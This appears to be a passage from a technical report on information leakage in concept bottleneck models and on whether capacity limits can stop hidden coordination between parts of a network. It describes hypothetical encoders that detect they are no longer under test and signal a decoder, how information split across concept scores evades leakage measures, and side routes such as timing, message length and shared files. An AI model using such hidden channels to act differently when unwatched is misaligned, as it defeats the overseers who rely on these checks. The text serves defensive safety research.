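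A strong penalty on I(Z;X|C) pulls each value towards one of a few targets, leaving little room for other information. A penalty on the total information in Z does not force the model to remove useful leakage, because better answers can offset the penalty whether or not a concept explains the information that improved them.

The results are compatible where the conditions are most alike. Almudévar and colleagues measured 78.3% accuracy on CUB with their weakest penalty, slightly above the ordinary model's 77.6%. Accuracy fell clearly only with the strongest penalty. A mild penalty may help by reducing overfitting, even though removing all leakage lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete.

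### What leakage measures can miss

On Shapes3D, the leakage score covered only floor colour and wall colour, so it could miss other leaked information. With the weak penalty, the score was only 2.5%, but the model classified the shape correctly every time. With the strong penalty, which left the model little besides the concepts, its accuracy was 30.1%. The interface with the weak penalty must therefore have carried the answer itself.

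Galliamov and colleagues used two other measures. For the Oracle Impurity Score, they trained small networks to predict each concept from the score for another concept, then compared the results with how well the true concepts predict one another. The Niche Impurity Score tests whether a concept can be predicted from scores that should be unrelated to it. On CUB, the penalty lowered the soft model's Oracle score from 4.69 to about 2.0 and its Niche score from 66.3 to 62.3.

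These reductions are hard to interpret. The hard model with independent training, which should have little or no leakage that helps with the task, had an Oracle score of 3.77, well above the penalised soft model's. Parisini and colleagues also found that hard models score well above zero on both measures, and that the Oracle score varies widely when recalculated on the same model. Almudévar and colleagues were more positive, finding that across their models the Oracle score's rank correlation with their own measure was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset. The score may therefore help to rank models that leak very different amounts, but it can't be used to tell how many bits leak.

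Parisini and colleagues propose two measures of leakage based on mutual information. Concepts-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. To check these measures, they replaced every predicted concept with the true one and recorded how much accuracy the model lost. Two models trained on a dataset of 3D shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, but after the replacement one lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The measures distinguished these models, and across eight test settings concepts-task leakage correlated with the loss of accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84.

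But both leakage scores can miss information that is split between two concept scores. Suppose the answer is yes or no equally often, and so is some detail of the input that is unrelated to the answer. The encoder hides the detail in the last digits of one concept score, and hides whether the detail matches the answer in the last digits of another. Each hidden value is independent of the answer and of the other hidden value, so neither leakage score rises, even though a decoder that reads both can recover the answer exactly.

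Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering all the scores together. They estimate I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the answer that the soft concepts add to the true ones, by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both. In tests on synthetic data, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the leakage. It also depended on the classifier, and some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. The quantity itself is also limited, because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts are known. On CUB, the complete concepts determine the species, so the true value is zero whatever other information the scores carry.

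Measures that look for another concept or a withheld feature have a similar limitation, because a message about anything else need not raise them.

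## Whether a limit can be small enough to stop hidden coordination

Leakage measures can miss hidden messages, so a designer may want a limit that leaves too little room for them. Such messages could allow hidden coordination, where two parts of a model act together on information or plans that their task doesn't call for. For example, an encoder might detect that the model is no longer under test and send a signal that changes the decoder's behaviour.

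### Adding up uses and routes

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, one real number with Gaussian noise carries at most 0.5 bits per use. Over 100 uses it carries at most 50 bits, provided the model draws new noise each time. Getting close to 50 bits requires an efficient code. If the encoder repeats one number 100 times and the receiver averages the copies, the limit is only ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits. A designer still has to plan for 50 bits, because training might find a better code than repetition.

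An interface with N states has Nⁿ possible sequences over n uses, so it carries at most n log₂ N bits. This total matters only if the decoder retains information from earlier uses. If it keeps at most m bits between uses and each use adds at most C more, its behaviour at each use depends on at most m + C bits from the encoder, however long the system has run. Erasing the decoder's memory after every task therefore stops a message from building up over many tasks.

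Every other route from encoder to decoder adds to the total. A skip connection passes values from an early layer directly to a later one, and a shared memory lets one part read what another has written. To find all the routes, a designer can draw a line across a diagram of the system, with the encoder on one side and the decoder on the other, and count everything that crosses it. Here is a made-up system that runs for 100 steps:

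| Route | Limit | Maximum bits over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | 20 bits per step | 2,000 |
| Skip connection | One 16-bit value per step | 1,600 |
| Response time | 1,024 distinguishable delays per step | 1,000 |
| Shared notes file | 1,024 bytes, read once at the end | 8,192 |
| Total | | 12,792 |

The interface accounts for less than a sixth of the total. If the decoder read a new version of the file at every step, the file alone could carry 819,200 bits.

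A limit can stop hidden coordination only if it covers every route that can carry information. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes ordinary text but also passes continuous internal values from one step to the next. Limiting only the text would leave those values unrestricted.

A signal with few possible values can still carry a lot of information through its timing. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) counts the possible messages in an experiment where an AI research agent submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement. If there are seven improvements in 50 submissions, the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories,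 or 23.7 bits.

Variable message length also adds to the total information a message can carry, as it does with quantized codes. The choice of how many tokens to send, from 0 to 16, can carry 4.1 bits by itself. Padding every message to the same length and releasing it at a fixed time prevents length and timing from carrying information.

### Checking a limit with a trained sender and receiver

A designer can test the calculated limit by trying to send random bits:

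1. Keep the interface exactly as it is in use, including its noise and rounding, and replace the encoder and decoder with a new sender and receiver.
2. Give the sender k random bits and train both networks together so that the receiver recovers them.
3. Test the pair on new random bits and measure the receiver's average cross-entropy loss L, in bits, summed over the k bits.

The interface then carries at least k − L bits, apart from sampling error. If k is 20 and L is 12, at least 8 bits get through. If the formula gave a limit of 5 bits, the designer has found a fault, such as noise that the software turned off or a scale that varies with the input. Running the check with every route open can also reveal a route that the designer forgot to count.

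If the pair fails, the designer learns much less, because the check covers only the pair that training found, while the formula covers every possible encoder and decoder. A pair that learned only repetition would get at most 3.3 bits through 100 uses, which could carry almost 50. Larger networks or longer training might do better, and so might the real encoder and decoder, which have trained together on a different task.

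A message can also be present but hard to read. In a comment on *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023), Erik Jenner notes that if all the layers of a network have the same width and its activation function is reversible, random weights make the network reversible with probability one. The output then contains all the information in the input, but not in an easily usable form. So if a receiver can't decode an output, the information may still be there.

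### How little a hidden message needs

One bit is enough to signal a condition, such as whether the model is being tested. If both parts already hold the same N plans in their weights, log₂ N bits are enough to choose one. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 plans, and 20 bits for about a million.

A penalty on average information would barely discourage a rare signal, since a condition that occurs on one input in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits per input.

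Some coordination needs no extra message. A decoder that receives the label "stop sign" as part of its task can change its behaviour whenever that label arrives. If both parts can count steps, they can act together at step 1,000. A limit on the interface doesn't prevent either case.

A limit low enough to block every one-bit message would also rule out almost any useful task. Even an interface with exactly ten states, one for each digit, could carry a hidden signal if the decoder remembers earlier uses. The signal could be an unusual sequence of digits, though sending it would make a few answers wrong.

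### Shared knowledge and computation on either side

A few bits can do a lot because a cap limits only information that varies with the input. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so sharing what they contain uses none of the bits the cap allows.

Bertran and colleagues show how much a short message can convey when the sender and receiver share knowledge. In their experiment, an explorer agent searched for a good way to train a model, using the model's scores on a validation set as a guide. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a short prompt. New agents then tried to reproduce the result from this prompt and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation set. All the agents ran on Claude Opus, so they had the same background knowledge.

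One strategy, for training a small language model, involved about 30 non-default choices. Five fresh agents matched the explorer's performance from a 16-token prompt, because abbreviations such as "12L d768" (12 layers, 768 dimensions) were enough for agents with prior knowledge of the field. Performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and two other settings. Across eight tasks, 32-token prompts largely reproduced the explorers' results.

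These messages were open, and 16 tokens can carry far more than 20 bits, so the experiment doesn't show how short a hidden message could be. Parts of one network that trained together might need fewer bits, because training can give them a private code for only the plans they use.

A cap also doesn't limit how much computation happens on either side. An encoder could compare a million stored plans and send only the index of the best one, and the decoder could then do any amount of computation to carry it out.

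Sheffield and colleagues propose measuring uninterrupted computation by the length of the longest chain of a model's steps that does not pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as a token of ordinary text. To make this length definite, they represent the model as a circuit of at most 10²⁶ gates, each of which turns two 32-bit values into one. In a standard transformer, the length is roughly proportional to the number of layers, because the model writes a token after each pass through them.

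A capped interface would usually not count as an interpretable bottleneck. Sheffield and colleagues require such a bottleneck's outputs to get their meanings from pre-training on human-understandable material, and they exclude values that gradients pass through during training. An interface with 2¹⁷ learned codes carries at most about as much information as one text token, but its codes have no meanings from such pre-training, and a straight-through estimator passes gradients through them. If a 40-layer network has such an interface in the middle, an uninterpreted computation can still run through all 40 layers.

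A tight limit might even make one part more likely to become an optimizer. johnswentworth (2023) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an information bottleneck can force a system to use an internal model, much as it can force the use of a mesa-optimizer. For example, an encoder with too few bits to send instructions for every situation might instead send a short description of a goal, and the decoder would have to work out how to reach it. Nobody has shown that capped interfaces produce this behavior.

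### What a small total still prevents

A small total blocks messages that are long and new to the decoder. Suppose the encoder reads a random password of ten letters and digits, which has 59.5 bits of entropy. If the decoder receives only one 20-bit integer, its chance of guessing the password is at most one in 800 billion. A small total also blocks a user's document, a detailed map of an unfamiliar place, or a plan that the encoder has just worked out and the decoder doesn't know. A noise-based cap of 20 bits gives a weaker guarantee, as shown earlier with Fano's inequality.

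Bertran and colleagues also tested messages whose content the receiver could not already know. They gave explorers access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 recorded checkpoints, the model scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on separate test data. These gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short prompts, presumably because the gains depended on particular validation examples that those agents had never seen. Checking whether gains survived compression distinguished overfitted checkpoints from the rest with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Short prompts therefore conveyed general strategies better than details of the data.

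Plans that need frequent updates also require a lot of capacity. Reporting a position on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes 20 bits each time. If an interface carries 20 bits per step and the task needs 15 of them, only 5 are left for a hidden message, so it can update the position only once every four steps. To update it more often, the encoder would have to leave out information that the task needs. This would raise the task loss, so training would discourage the message.

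This pressure is much weaker when the cap is well above what the task needs. A digit classifier that needs 3.3 bits leaves 16.7 bits of a 20-bit interface free, and a hidden message can use them without reducing accuracy. The pressure also ends when training does, so it doesn't stop an encoder from giving up accuracy to send a message on a rare input that never appeared in training.

Spare capacity may often stay unused. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth suggests that networks start out passing very little information between distant parts. On this view, a channel forms only if training adjusts every piece along the route, so training would create channels only where they help and would keep them as small as possible. The post presents this as a "mental model and intuitive story" and warns that an unintended channel could form alongside an intended one if the same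 weights control both. Jenner's reversible network is a counterexample to the starting assumption, at least when information means mutual information. If hidden coordination itself lowers the training loss, training would favour the channel that coordination needs.

### Bits observed and bits of optimization

A limit on bits would be more reassuring if it also limited what the decoder could do with them. Wentworth once conjectured that observing n more bits about the environment lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimization.

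To make this precise, he gave the system a random goal G, written as a long string of fair coin flips. The system takes an action A, which combines with an unknown fact O about the environment to produce an outcome Y. The number of bits of optimization is the largest mutual information I(G;Y) that any rule for choosing actions can achieve. It measures how finely the system can steer the outcome towards whichever goal it has.

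In the simplest case, A and O are single bits, O is a fair coin flip, and Y is 1 exactly when A and O differ. A system that can't observe O gets a random outcome whatever it does, which is zero bits of optimization. If it can observe O, it can choose the outcome, which is one bit of optimization. The conjecture predicts this gain of one bit from one observed bit.

The conjecture is false in general. Wentworth gave a counterexample, building on suggestions by Yair Halberstadt, in which the observation O is a random 50-bit password. The action consists of a guess at the password and a million-bit message. The outcome equals the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise. The system achieves about a billionth of a bit on average without the password and about a million bits with it, so observing 50 bits adds far more than 50.

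Observing a single bit can also add many bits of optimization. Suppose the action is an n-bit number and O is a fair coin flip that determines whether only even or only odd numbers get through, with the rest becoming zero. A system that knows O can convey n − 1 bits, while one that doesn't loses half its messages and conveys about n/2 bits, so one bit of observation nearly doubles the amount of optimization. Wentworth expected that one observed bit can at most roughly double the amount of optimization, plus a small extra amount, but he did not prove it.

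A similar-sounding theorem does hold. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of a system. If X is the initial state, Y the final state and A the controller's action, then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here B is the largest entropy reduction that a controller with no information about X could achieve, over all distributions of the initial state. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, derives the bound from conditional entropies. Once the action is known, the controller is equivalent to one that always takes it, so H(X|A) − H(Y|A) is at most B. Knowing the action cannot raise the average entropy of the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Combining these inequalities gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A), and the last two terms are the mutual information I(X;A).

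The theorem is compatible with the password example because of how it defines B. In a version where the right password sets a million random bits to zero and a wrong one leaves them unchanged, B is already a million bits, because a fixed guess would succeed under an initial distribution that made it correct. The 50 bits of observation can add at most 50 bits to this.

The theorem gives little reason to think a capped interface is safe. A decoder with powerful plans stored in its weights can have a large B before it receives any message, and a short message may determine whether it uses one of those plans. Entropy reduction is also a poor measure of harm, because a harmful action can increase entropy.

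### Memory in networks with analog noise

A hidden plan that develops over many steps needs memory. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, and noise in this state limits how long they can retain information.

The theorems on this subject use formal languages, which are sets of strings. A network reads a string one symbol at a time. It recognises a language if, for some fixed ε > 0, it ends in an accepting state with probability at least ½ + ε for every string in the language and at most ½ − ε for every other string. A language is regular if a machine with finitely many states can recognise it.

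Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, showed that networks with analog noise can recognise only regular languages, and can recognise all of them if the noise never exceeds some small size. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (journal version *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution*, 1999), proved that Gaussian noise is much more restrictive. It limits a network to languages where, for some fixed r, the last r symbols of a string determine whether it belongs, apart from a finite list of short strings. Such a network cannot recognise the set of strings that begin with 0, because it would have to remember the first symbol however long the string was.

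The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network's state stays in a bounded region.
- Every step adds new, independent noise to the whole state.
- The noise is wide enough to carry any state into one common region.
- The same network has to work for strings of every length.

The designer may choose the weights, the number of neurons and the strength of the noise, but none of these choices avoids the limit.

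In the proof, Maass and Sontag show that at each step, with probability at least some constant c > 0, the new state is drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the old state. Any difference between two distributions of states therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − c per step. After r steps, two different pasts can change the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)^r. Once this is below 2ε, the gap in that probability between accepted and rejected inputs, symbols more than r steps back can no longer affect the answer. For an accuracy of 75%, r is 69 when c = 0.01 and about 693,000 when c = 0.000001.

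By the theorem, old information eventually fades, but this can take longer than any real run. Suppose a network stores one bit as +1 or −1. Each step adds Gaussian noise to the value, and the network then resets it to +1 or −1 according to its sign. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the stored bit is right only 51% of the time after ten steps. At a ratio of 16, it stays at least 75% reliable for about 11,000 steps. If the network instead stores 25 copies at a ratio of 1 and resets them all to the sign of their average, the bit stays that reliable for about 1.2 million steps.

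Noise is a much weaker limit on networks without recurrence. Maass and Sontag proved that any feedforward network of threshold units has a noisy counterpart with the same number of units and nearly the same output, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The construction multiplies the weights and thresholds by a large factor, which makes the signals much larger than the noise. This works because the noise enters before the activation function, where nothing bounds the signal. A designer who wants noise to shorten a network's memory therefore has to bound the signal first, as with any noisy interface. The noise also has to reach all of the memory. For example, a language model that can reread the tokens it has written has an exact record that noise in its internal values doesn't erase.

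Rounding the state can make some computations across steps easier. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies diagonal state-space models, a kind of recurrent network. With floating-point arithmetic, these models cannot implement a counter that returns to its starting value after an even number of steps, but with unsigned-integer quantization they can implement every such counter. Quantization therefore limits how much a state can hold, but it can also let a network count reliably, and two parts of the network could use that count to act at the same step without sending a message.

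### Experiments with learned optimizers

A limited search found no experiment that tested capacity limits against learned optimizers. The closest result is from *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), which reports that stronger noise during training pushed small networks towards separate modules but also increased their test error, measured with the noise turned off. The experiment did not look for optimizers or messages between modules.

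Researchers could test this directly by deliberately training an encoder and decoder to coordinate. The encoder would recognise some condition, and the decoder would respond with one of several stored plans. Researchers could then retrain copies of the model under different caps and measure how often the coordination persisted and how much task performance fell. They would have to vary the number of plans, how much new detail each plan needed and how often it changed, since these determine how many bits the coordination requires. Even if a cap stopped the planted coordination, it might not work when training produces an optimizer that nobody planted.
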